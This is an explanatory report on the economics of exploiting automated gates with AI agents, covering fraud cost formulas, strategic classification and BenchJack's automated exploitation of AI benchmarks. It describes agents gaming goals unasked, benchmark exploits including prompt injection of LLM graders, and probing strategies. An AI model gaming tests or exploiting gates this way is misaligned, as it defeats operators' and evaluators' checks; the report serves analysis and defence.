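# How AI agents change the cost of finding and repeating exploits of automated gates

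## What is an automated gate, and how is it exploited?

An automated gate is a system that approves or rejects submissions by rule, test or model, with little or no human review. Employers use such gates to screen job applications, insurers to process small claims, and software projects to test proposed code changes. A submitter is any person, firm or AI agent that sends something to a gate for approval. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People have always searched for flaws in gates and exploited the ones they found. AI agents can now do some of this searching, and they can exploit a known flaw with thousands of submissions.

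Suppose a company uses software to approve expense claims under $75 without human review. An employee photographs a receipt, types in the amount and uploads the claim. The software checks that the date is recent, the typed amount matches the receipt, the merchant is a permitted type and nobody has uploaded the same image before. If the claim passes, the company reimburses the employee with their next salary.

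Suppose the last check compares image files, so a second photograph of the same receipt counts as a new purchase. This is a loophole, a flaw that lets a submission pass without the quality the gate exists to check. An exploit is a working method of using a loophole, in this case submitting a second photograph to claim the same lunch again. Every duplicate the company pays is a wrongful approval, meaning the gate approved a submission it should have rejected.

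The employee who works this out incurs a discovery cost once. It consists of the time spent thinking, perhaps a few claims sent only to learn from the verdicts what the software accepts (probing), and the risk that somebody notices. Each further claim incurs only the replication cost, a minute or so with a phone. Whether the exploit is profitable depends largely on how often its user can repeat it. Repetition works unusually well against software. A checker that passes the first duplicate will pass the five-hundredth for the same reason, while a tired clerk might miss one duplicate and catch the next. Wrongful approvals that share a cause in this way are correlated approvals, and they continue until someone at the company changes the check. The exposure window is the time from the first use of the exploit to that change.

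### Why a gate measures a proxy

The company could find out whether a lunch was a business lunch by telephoning the people who ate it, but the call would cost more than the lunch. So the gate checks a proxy, which is a document, score or passed test that is cheap to check and usually accompanies the quality that matters. A receipt is a good proxy as long as the easiest way to get one is to buy something. When a plausible receipt takes less effort than the purchase, someone can submit a receipt without having bought anything, and the software will not detect this because it examines only the receipt.

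Automated gates also reject submissions they should approve. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) reports that résumé screeners reject qualified people who describe the right experience in unexpected words or under an unfamiliar job title. In the paper's notation, f(c, j) = 1 if the system passes candidate c for job j, and q(c, j) = 1 if the candidate is qualified. A wrongful rejection is f = 0 with q = 1, and a wrongful approval is f = 1 with q = 0. A gate's operator sees f for every submission but q for hardly any, which is one reason loopholes can stay open for so long.

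Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who can observe qualifications and work history but must infer everything else from reports that applicants write about themselves. These reports are a proxy that some applicants can embellish more easily than others, and the employer cannot see that difference. If two people have the same record and one sends a glowing report, that person may be the better match or just better at embellishing. As this hidden skill becomes more unequal among people with the same record, the best hiring rule (judged by the quality of the matches minus the resources applicants use to embellish) converges on ignoring the reports altogether, which Qian and Yu call "strategic feature collapse". The result depends on unequal skill, so it might not hold if an AI tool made everyone equally good at embellishment.

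Reviewers' scores for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships, a prestigious European research funding scheme, have lost much of their meaning. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, relays an analysis by Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula, which found that the share of proposals above a given score followed a consistent trend from 2018 to 2024, then jumped in 2025. So many proposals now score near the top that the funder cannot use the scores to choose among them. Bulla and Mikula blame AI. The proposals may well have improved, but the funder has the same problem either way. This is not an automated gate, because expert reviewers award the scores.

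### Friction

Friction is the effort or expense of submitting. (The résumé-screening paper uses the word to mean the share of qualified candidates whom a system rejects.) The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* that older institutions relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received. This kept out many weak or false submissions, because someone with a strong application will give up a day to write it, while someone with a slim chance mostly won't.

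Operators could therefore tolerate a fairly inaccurate gate. Suppose the expense checker wrongly approves one false claim in twenty. If employees submit ten false claims a year, the company can expect to pay one every two years. If they submit ten thousand, it can expect to pay about five hundred a year, even though the checker is just as accurate.

Application numbers also rose when applying became easier before generative AI. *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions* examined the Common Application, a platform that lets American students send a single application to all member colleges. The study found that colleges received more applications after joining, and that a smaller share of the students they accepted enrolled. It interprets this as a gain in student choice, which is fair, because friction is a crude filter and had evidently kept away some students whom the colleges were happy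 to admit.

### Four kinds of submitter

Using AI on a submission is not in itself an exploit. If an employee has an AI tool fill in the expense form for a lunch that really took place, the result is still correct and the employee types less. A qualified candidate who rewords a résumé so that the screener passes it is correcting the gate's error. Schneier does not object to job seekers polishing their résumés with AI, since wealthy people have long paid for that kind of help. He does object to lying about identity or experience and to cheating in interviews.

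Even honest use of AI makes the essay a weaker proxy, because a polished essay no longer sets its writer apart. It can also backfire on the applicant. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used commercial detection tools and found that 56% of applicants in the latest cycle had sent at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written. In a survey that the paper cites, only 30% of college applicants reported using AI on their essays, and only a fifth of those reported using it for a final draft. The essays got better, but applicants who sent AI-written ones were admitted less often than similar applicants who had not used AI. Detection tools make mistakes, and the two groups may differ in ways the data miss, so it is not certain that the essays caused the penalty.

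The opportunist is a submitter who would never spend a week looking for a loophole but will use one that takes no effort. In the expense example, this is the colleague who hears about the duplicate receipts over coffee. Someone else has already found the loophole, and the effort was most of what had been stopping the colleague.

An organised fraudster puts effort into finding an exploit, then repeats it under many identities. Doing this on a large scale did not require language models. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes how the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments in 2017 after inviting the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Perhaps half were submitted under stolen identities, and 1.3 million came from a single template with some words changed. The fakes were crude enough to spot with a quick look.

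The remaining kind of submitter is an agent that games a gate without being asked to. For example, an employee tells an agent to get the month's expenses reimbursed, and it submits whatever claims the checker will pay. Schneier considers AI systems that hack inadvertently more dangerous than those that people instruct to hack, because nobody may ever find out. In one of his examples, the owner of a robot vacuum wanted it to stop bumping into furniture, so he trained it with a reward for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

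The expense checker receives the same duplicate photograph whether an opportunist, a fraudster or an overzealous agent sent it. The image file doesn't show the sender's intent, which matters a good deal to an auditor or a court.

### Exploiting a gate and flooding it

Flooding means sending so many submissions that reviewers cannot examine them properly, whether or not any of them pass. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI system and sent in the result. The submissions did harm by taking up the editors' reading time, even though the submitters had not found a loophole. The magazine reopened once the editors believed they could tell human stories from machine-written ones.

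Schneier's 2021 essay describes an experiment in which researchers used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The volume was modest, but the administrators accepted every comment as the view of a real person until the researchers identified the comments and asked for their removal.

Flooding can still make exploits easier. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how organisations screen new ideas, evaluators with too much to read rely more on rules of thumb, which tend to count against novelty. A submission without merit can also satisfy a rule of thumb more easily than it can pass a careful reading. Better sorting can reduce the reading somewhat. The paper cites work by Kireyev and colleagues on 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. A model that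 combined human and AI ratings found every finalist while people reviewed 28.4% fewer entries than if they had worked down a list sorted by average expert score. If that proportion held, growth of about 40% in submissions would cancel the reduction.

Many institutions use software to screen submissions. Employers flooded with applications use AI tools to review them, as Schneier notes, and courts use AI to triage filings. So a flood of submissions to human reviewers can lead an institution to add an automated gate, which has its own loopholes.

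### Schneier's 2021 prediction

*The Coming AI Hackers*, which Schneier wrote for the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School, introduced the idea that AI would search rule systems of every kind for loopholes. He had already compared tax law to software in *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020). He argues that the tax code is a series of algorithms that takes a year's financial information and returns an amount owed, and that like any software it contains mistakes. Most are useless to a hacker. For example, a drafting error in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody can use it to lower a tax bill. Other mistakes are very profitable to exploit, such as those that let American technology companies combine Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift profits to places with little or no tax. Tax attorneys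 and accountants have been the ones to find such loopholes. Schneier saw no reason why AI systems should not eventually find thousands of them, in banking regulations and political processes as well as in tax law.

He uses "hack" more narrowly than this report uses "exploit". A hack follows the rules while subverting their intent, and he says outright that hacking is not cheating. Claiming the same lunch twice is cheating, but this report still counts it as an exploit because the gate pays the second claim.

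The essay names three dimensions along which computers change hacking: speed, scale and scope. Later accounts, including Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* and *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025), add sophistication. Speed and sophistication mainly affect discovery. A search that took people months might take hours, and it might find combinations of rules too intricate for a person to keep in mind. Scale concerns repetition. Schneier's example is DoNotPay, an automated service that helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. Many of those tickets may have deserved to be overturned, so automated repetition is not always abuse. Scope concerns how many decisions people hand to machines, such as bail, bank loans and hiring, and hence how many gates there are to exploit.

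Schneier conceded that much of this was speculative. He called a world full of AI hackers "still a science-fiction problem", though not a stupid one. Most examples of AI systems gaming their goals came from simulations. Before an AI system could start on a real rule system, someone would have to put the rules into a form that a computer can process, set a goal and supply feedback on progress. He guessed that finance would come first, because its rules are the most algorithmic.

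He also expected ambiguity to protect most human institutions for a while. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim in the essay that loosely defined systems are more vulnerable because they leave more room for interpretation. The two claims are compatible if ambiguity creates loopholes but also makes them hard for a machine to search for. In that case, ambiguity protects institutions only while machines handle ordinary language badly.

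The prediction has held up well for software. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The public evidence for tax law is much thinner. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes a November 2025 article in the journal *Tax Notes* whose authors believe that OpenAI's model o1 produced the first publicly disclosed tax-minimisation strategy to come from a language model. This is a single example, but they had predicted in 2022 that a model would do this from the text of the tax authorities alone, without anyone coding the rules by hand, and they say that it now has. If so, hand-coding the rules, one of Schneier's preconditions, is largely no longer necessary.

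Schneier now expects AI models to be as good at finding tax loopholes as they are at finding software flaws, and he is confident that the big investment banks are already trying this in secret. He gives no evidence about the banks, and he writes "We have no idea" about how many loopholes remain to be found. He also expects many of the models' suggestions to fail, so lawyers and accountants will have to check them.

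An expense checker meets his original conditions better than tax law does. Its rules already exist as software, although a submitter usually has to infer them by probing. The submitter's goal is a payment, and the decision can arrive within seconds, whereas a taxpayer may wait years to learn whether a scheme holds up in an audit. But the company can rewrite a faulty check in days, while a country generally needs years to amend its tax code.

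## When does exploiting a gate pay?

An exploit pays when its approvals are worth more than the search for the loophole, the submissions and the risk of punishment cost together. For a submitter who sends N submissions through one loophole, the expected profit is:

profit = N(pV − c − qF) − D

Here p is the chance that the gate approves a submission, and V is what an approval is worth to the submitter. The replication cost is c, and the discovery cost is D. The chance that someone catches a given submission is q, and F is the penalty that follows. The part in brackets is the margin, the average gain from one more submission. The exploit has repaid its discovery cost when the margins add up to D:

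break-even volume = D / (pV − c − qF)

If the margin is negative, every further submission adds to the expected loss, and no volume can rescue the exploit.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, an insurer's software pays claims of $400 without human review. A fraudster working by hand spends $20,000 worth of time finding a loophole and $50 worth on each false claim. Half the claims pass, so the expected payout, pV, is $200. The insurer catches one claim in a hundred and the penalty is $10,000, so the expected penalty, qF, is $100. The margin per claim is $200 − $50 − $100 = $50, so the fraudster breaks even at 400 claims.

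A second fraudster uses an AI agent, which finds the loophole for $500 and prepares each claim for 50 cents. The margin rises to $99.50 per claim. Five claims net $497.50, so the fraudster recovers the search cost on the sixth. Each of the two middle rows of the table changes only one of the two costs.

| | D | c | Margin | Break-even volume | Profit on 100 claims | Profit on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
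| By hand | $20,000 | $50 | $50 | 400 | −$15,000 | $30,000 |
| Cheap discovery only | $500 | $50 | $50 | 10 | $4,500 | $49,500 |
| Cheap replication only | $20,000 | $0.50 | $99.50 | 202 | −$10,050 | $79,500 |
| Agent does both | $500 | $0.50 | $99.50 | 6 | $9,450 | $99,000 |

The more claims someone can send, the more cheap replication is worth to them relative to cheap discovery. In this example, the two are worth about the same at 394 claims, and cheap discovery is worth more below that. An opportunist using someone else's exploit has no discovery cost, so they profit from the first submission if the margin is positive.

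The formula assumes that every submission has the same odds of success, regardless of what happened to earlier ones, which is often untrue of real gates. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being caught, and the scheme ends the first time the insurer catches one. The fraudster then has about a 2% chance of getting 400 claims through, but about a 94% chance of getting six through. An exploit that recovers its cost after only a few claims is therefore safer as well as cheaper.

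Expected profit also depends on whether approvals are correlated. A p of 0.5 could mean that half the claims pass, or that the loophole has an even chance of working every time or never. In the second case, the fraudster can send one claim and stop if it fails. With the agent's costs and 100 planned claims, the expected profit is then about $14,400 instead of $9,450.

### What AI does not make cheaper

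An agent lowers D and c but has little effect on V or F, which soon matter most in the example. Once c is 50 cents, the margin is $99.50, and it can't exceed pV − qF, which is $100. Cutting c again to 5 cents raises the margin by less than half a percent. But if the insurer doubled its detection rate, qF would rise to $200 and the margin would fall to minus 50 cents, so the agent's claims would lose money at any volume. A submission fee would also reduce the margin, because it adds to c no matter how little the agent costs to run.

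V depends on cashing out, which means turning an approval into something the submitter can use. An agent can write a thousand insurance claims, but a thousand payments into one bank account would look suspicious. If collecting each payment without attracting attention costs the fraudster $100, V falls from $400 to $300. The manual fraudster's margin then drops to zero, while the agent's drops to $49.50 and its break-even volume rises from 6 to 11, which is still very low. Other approvals are harder to cash out. For example, getting a résumé past a screener only earns an interview, where an applicant who lied about his experience still has to convince the interviewer.

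An approval can also lose value as more people obtain it, as high scores did for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. When that happens, a submitter who finds a loophole benefits most while few others know about it.

F varies widely between submitters. Suppose the employee with the duplicate receipts gains $40 per claim and would lose a job worth $50,000 to them if caught. Even if every claim passes and takes no effort, the scheme is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 1,250 per claim. AI makes almost no difference to this employee. A fraudster abroad who uses stolen identities may lose only the identity if caught, so the costs that AI lowers could be most of their total cost.

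### When a test stops separating good from bad

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses a closely related choice as a game between the designer of a test and the people who take it. In its opening example, drawn from education research, the number of books in the parents' house predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school might want to use that number in admissions. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

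In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other player, Contestant, sees f and may change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). He chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises his payoff from −1 to +1 before that cost, so he changes his features only if he can reach an accepted y at a cost below 2. Jury wants the final labels to match what the applicants deserved on their original features.

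In the profit formula, Contestant makes one submission (N = 1), already knows the rule (D = 0), is certain of approval (p = 1) and faces no penalty (q = 0). Faking is then profitable if V > c, so the test separates good applicants from bad ones only if faking costs the bad ones at least as much as acceptance is worth to them.

Jury can use this condition to set its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a school wants families who own more than 100 books, that a book costs $10 and that every family values a place at $500. If the school requires 101 books, a family with 60 will buy 41 more for $410. If the school requires 150, a family with 100 would have to spend $500 for a place it values at $500, so it gains nothing. A family with 101 spends $490 and gets in. The school now admits exactly the families it wanted, but many of them have had to buy books they didn't need. *The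 Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged applicants have to spend.

If the price of a book fell to 10 cents, the school would have to require 5,100 books to keep the same families out. If books were free, every family could meet any requirement, and the school would have to admit all of them or none. An AI tool that writes a persuasive cover letter for a few cents has much the same effect on cover letters. Qian and Yu's employer ends up in a similar position for a different reason, unequal skill at embellishment. A gate can remain useful if it checks something that AI has not made easier for the wrong applicants to produce, such as a payment record held by a bank.

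Hardt and colleagues show that for a broad class of cost functions, including the bookshelf kind, Jury can efficiently compute a rule that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Even the best achievable accuracy can be poor, as it is when books are free.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that Jury knows what faking costs. This is a strong assumption when AI tools change the cost from one year to the next, but it may not need to hold exactly. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at what it costs a spammer to alter a message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the guess was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming.

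*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption. In its model, the designer announces a rule, watches how the next applicant responds, adjusts the rule and repeats. The paper measures success by "Stackelberg regret", which compares the designer's average loss with the loss the best single rule in hindsight would have produced, given how applicants would have responded to that rule. The measure applies even if an adversary picks the applicants. But low regret may still leave the designer with high losses if faking becomes much easier halfway through, because the best single rule for the whole period could be a bad one.

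In these models, the discovery cost D is zero because the rule is published. Many operators keep their rules secret, which raises D. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile defence, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule by probing, but they allow that a good classifier may sometimes need it.

### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

Many internet users take few precautions, yet most come to no harm in a given year. If users were only as safe as their weakest defence, there should be far more victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone who attacks a million people has to pay for a million attempts, and the total has to be profitable on average. For example, some people protect their bank accounts with their dog's name. Learning a dog's name would occasionally get an attacker into an account, but finding out the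 names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. In the formula, p is tiny and c is not, so the margin is negative even though some of the accounts hold plenty of money.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley argues that criminals targeting the two billion people then online must profit on average, with finite gains and non-zero costs. They must therefore keep their costs manageable as the number of targets grows, or have an efficient way to find the few targets worth attacking. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he pointed out that attackers also face false positives, which are targets that take effort and yield nothing. As viable targets become rarer, the share of them that attackers can profitably attack drops dramatically.

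The margin is positive only if the success rate p is greater than (c + qF)/V. In the insurance example without any penalty, a fraudster working by hand needs more than 12.5% of claims to pass, while one with an agent needs more than 0.125%. An expected penalty of $100 per claim raises these thresholds to 37.5% and about 25%. An agent therefore makes a very low success rate profitable only if failed attempts go unpunished.

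This work suggests that a gate with a well-known weakness can go unexploited for years because exploiting it has never been worthwhile for anyone. An operator who takes those years as proof that the gate is sound could be surprised by exploits when D and c fall.

### Small targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will cause this kind of change in computer crime. In their "toy economic model", which has the same form as the profit formula, the value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. So attackers have concentrated on popular products, even though these have the best defences, and have mostly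 left the rest alone.

Some invented figures show how this can reverse. Suppose each affected user is worth $1 to an attacker. An exploit for the product with 10 million users costs $1 million to find and makes a $9 million profit. An exploit for the product with 10,000 users costs $50,000 to find and loses $40,000. If an agent can find the second exploit for $500, it makes a $9,500 profit. That is far less than the profit from the popular product, but there are many more small products, and an agent can work through them one after another.

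The same reasoning applies to gates. A small insurer might notice 400 extra claims, since it may not receive that many in a month. This used to protect it, because a fraudster working by hand could not file enough false claims to break even without risking notice. With an agent's costs, 20 false claims would make a profit of $1,490, while the same claims made by hand would lose $19,000. A fraudster who used an agent to repeat this at 1,000 small insurers, paying to find a new loophole at each, would make about $1.5 million. The calculation assumes that the fraudster can find 1,000 such loopholes and collect 10,000 separate payouts. Collecting the payouts looks harder to automate.

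Carlini and colleagues also expect models to tailor attacks to individual victims, which used to take too much labour to do widely. To test this, they had models search the Enron emails for secrets that a criminal could sell or use for blackmail. The collection contains half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its flags were correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and part of their argument depends on models getting cheaper.

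In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues did not expect models to help much against well-defended targets, because models were still worse than experts at finding vulnerabilities. That expectation quickly became outdated. Mozilla has since used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in Firefox, one of the most carefully examined programs in the world.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have relied for over a decade on a shortage of skilled attackers, and that agents remove it. In their view, agents do not have to be experts, because when attempts cost almost nothing, a few successes pay for all the failures. They conclude that defenders should build their own hacking agents. This is a position paper, and its argument about profitability is based on earlier work on attackers' costs, not on measurements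 of anyone's profits.

Both papers treat failed attempts as nearly harmless to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues reason that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses 10% of the value. This is reasonable for an attacker who examines a private copy of the software. But each failed attempt at a live gate reaches the operator, who can record it, suspend the account or fix the check. Failures then raise q and shorten the exposure window, so attackers can probably tolerate fewer of them at a gate than in the settings these papers describe.

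### The falling price of model use

When a submitter uses an agent, D and c include payments for model use. AI companies charge by the token (a short word or part of one). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. But newer models often use many more tokens to produce the finished piece of work a submitter needs.

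Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by the token price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

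More recently, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slow to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. The fuller report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

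Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower decline. Using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores, Zhu estimated that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), with no decline in the last seven months. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

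The estimates of a 40% annual fall and a 13-fold fall describe different things. Zhu's index covers the full range of models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Gundlach and colleagues and Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a given score. Zhu's per-task data can't test the 13-fold estimate, which was published by the research organisation Epoch AI, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. For exploits, the lowest cost is the better guide, because a fraudster has no reason to pay for a more expensive model than the job requires. But benchmark questions have known answers, while an agent looking for a loophole may follow many false leads, and someone may have to check what it finds.

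Comparing the agent's cost with that of the human labour it replaces gives another estimate of D. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models cost more to run than they used to because they now complete longer tasks. On its figures, the longest tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share has not grown as the models improved. At 3%, the search that cost $20,000 by hand would cost $600. If half of such searches fail, the expected cost of a successful one is about $1,200, and the break-even volume in the insurance example is 13 claims. This estimate leaves out the cost of telling a real loophole from a false one.

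The cost of preparing one more false claim, c, should keep falling quickly because the task is fixed, and fixed tasks soon come within reach of cheap models. The cost of discovering easy loopholes should also keep falling quickly, but the cost of discovering difficult ones could stay high for some time. Finding a loophole in a well-defended gate may require the newest model and a long run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often inherently take more steps.

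If both costs in the insurance example fell by a further factor of 13, the fraudster with the agent would break even on the first claim instead of the sixth. The profit on 1,000 claims would rise by less than 1%, from $99,000 to about $99,900. Cheaper models would add little profit to a large fraud that is already profitable, but would make it worthwhile to exploit a gate that pays out only once or twice before someone fixes it.

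## How do AI agents find loopholes, and at what cost?

An agent can look for a loophole by reading the gate's rules or code, by probing the gate and learning from its verdicts, or by practicing offline on something that behaves like the gate. The options depend on what the submitter has access to. In the expense example, an employee can read the reimbursement policy if they have a copy, or submit unusual claims and see which ones the company pays if they don't. An employee who obtains the same receipt-checking software can test false receipts at home without anyone at the company noticing.

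### Reading the rules or the code

An agent that reads a gate's code looks for places where a rule does something its author did not intend. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose models to search operating systems, drivers and web applications for such flaws. Their agents map the program, choose the kinds of flaw most likely to occur in it, guess at specific flaws and run the program to test each guess. In the core of Apple's operating systems, an agent found a reversed comparison below a comment in which the programmer had written that a block of memory should be reused if it was large enough. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues think anyone who looked at the right lines would easily spot it, but a large program has far more lines than people have time to check.

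A submitter can guess at loopholes by reading, but at a live gate it can test those guesses only by sending something. Reading therefore reduces the number of probes but doesn't eliminate them.

### The arithmetic of probing

Suppose each probe costs a and succeeds with chance s, regardless of what happened to earlier probes. The first success then takes 1/s probes on average, so

expected discovery cost = a/s

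If one probe in 500 succeeds and each costs $0.40 in model use, the search costs $0.40 × 500 = $200 on average. At ten minutes a probe, a single agent working around the clock needs about three and a half days, and fifty agents need under two hours. Using fifty agents costs slightly more, about $210 on average, because the bill includes the unneeded probes that the other agents are running when one succeeds.

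A search can easily take more probes than average. After 500 probes there is still a 37% chance of having found nothing, and a submitter who wants a 95% chance of success has to budget for about 1,500 probes, or $600. These figures assume the gate has a loophole. If only one gate in ten has a loophole of this kind, and the submitter gives up on a gate after spending $600, each loophole found costs about $5,900, nearly all of it spent on gates without one.

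The formula also leaves out the chance that the operator catches the submitter. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of getting the submitter caught and shut out. That is five times the chance that the probe succeeds, so the submitter finds the loophole first only one time in six.

In practice, probes are rarely independent, and an agent that learns from each verdict can do much better than chance. For example, an employee who knows only that a person reviews claims above some amount between $1 and $256 can find that amount to the nearest dollar with eight claims, by halving the range each time. Verdicts that come with a score or a reason reveal even more. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying for reports of software flaws, has described accounts that used its verdicts as training signals.

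Parallel agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because copies of the same model tend to try the same approaches. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, avoided this by telling each agent to concentrate on a different file, since the agents might otherwise have found the same bug hundreds of times. They also had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and searched the highest-rated files first. Searching in this order raises s in the formula for the early probes.

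### Rehearsing offline

A submitter who practices on a private copy of the gate can fail 500 times without the operator seeing the attempts. If the gate uses a commercial language model to score cover letters, anyone can buy access to the same model, although the operator's instructions to it may stay secret.

The substitute may differ from the real gate, so some exploits that work on the substitute will fail on the real gate. If half fail, the average search cost in the example doubles from $200 to $400. But the submitter needs about two live submissions to succeed, and with the same 1% risk of intervention on each, the chance of succeeding before the operator intervenes rises from 17% to 98%. For a submitter who has something to lose, that is probably worth an extra $200.

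Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Their code and current balances are public, so an agent can rehearse an exploit almost perfectly. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave each agent a private copy of a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The agent had an hour to write a program that would leave it with more money than it started with. It could test any number of attempts on the copy without anyone losing real money.

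### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI agents are automated gates too, and their code is often public. An agent attempts a task, such as repairing a program or booking something on a website, and a scoring program accepts or rejects the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, built a system called BenchJack that searches benchmarks for loopholes. It directs a coding agent, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages:

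1. Reconnaissance: the agent maps the benchmark's scoring code and task files, and the points where material from the submitter reaches the scorer.
2. Flaw scan: it checks the benchmark against eight classes of flaw, with some help from conventional code-analysis tools, and records the location and severity of each flaw it finds.
3. Exploit construction: it writes a program meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks, runs it and keeps improving it.

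The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues made the score the target because checking a score is much easier than checking whether a reported flaw is real.

They derived the eight classes from earlier incidents:

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The submission shares an environment with the scorer and can interfere with it |
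| Answers shipped with the test | The submitter can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs material from the submitter as part of its own program |
| Prompt injection | Text in the submission acts as an instruction to the language model that grades it |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the expected words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
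| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the submitter could have fabricated |
| Excessive permissions | The submitter has powers that the task does not require |

Several of these flaws have close equivalents in other gates. The expense checker trusts untrusted output when it compares the typed amount with a receipt, since both come from the employee. Its duplicate check has a logic gap because it compares image files instead of purchases.

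BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks and near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that AI companies have widely used to compare models. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, the exploit passed less than 90% of the tasks overall but every task in one part.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but exploiting one usually made it possible to pass every task without reading any of them. A flaw in a single task hardly changes the score. If each task were an insurance claim, someone who found a loophole in one task would have to recover the cost of finding it from that claim alone, but could spread the cost of finding a loophole in the scorer across all the claims.

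Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable.

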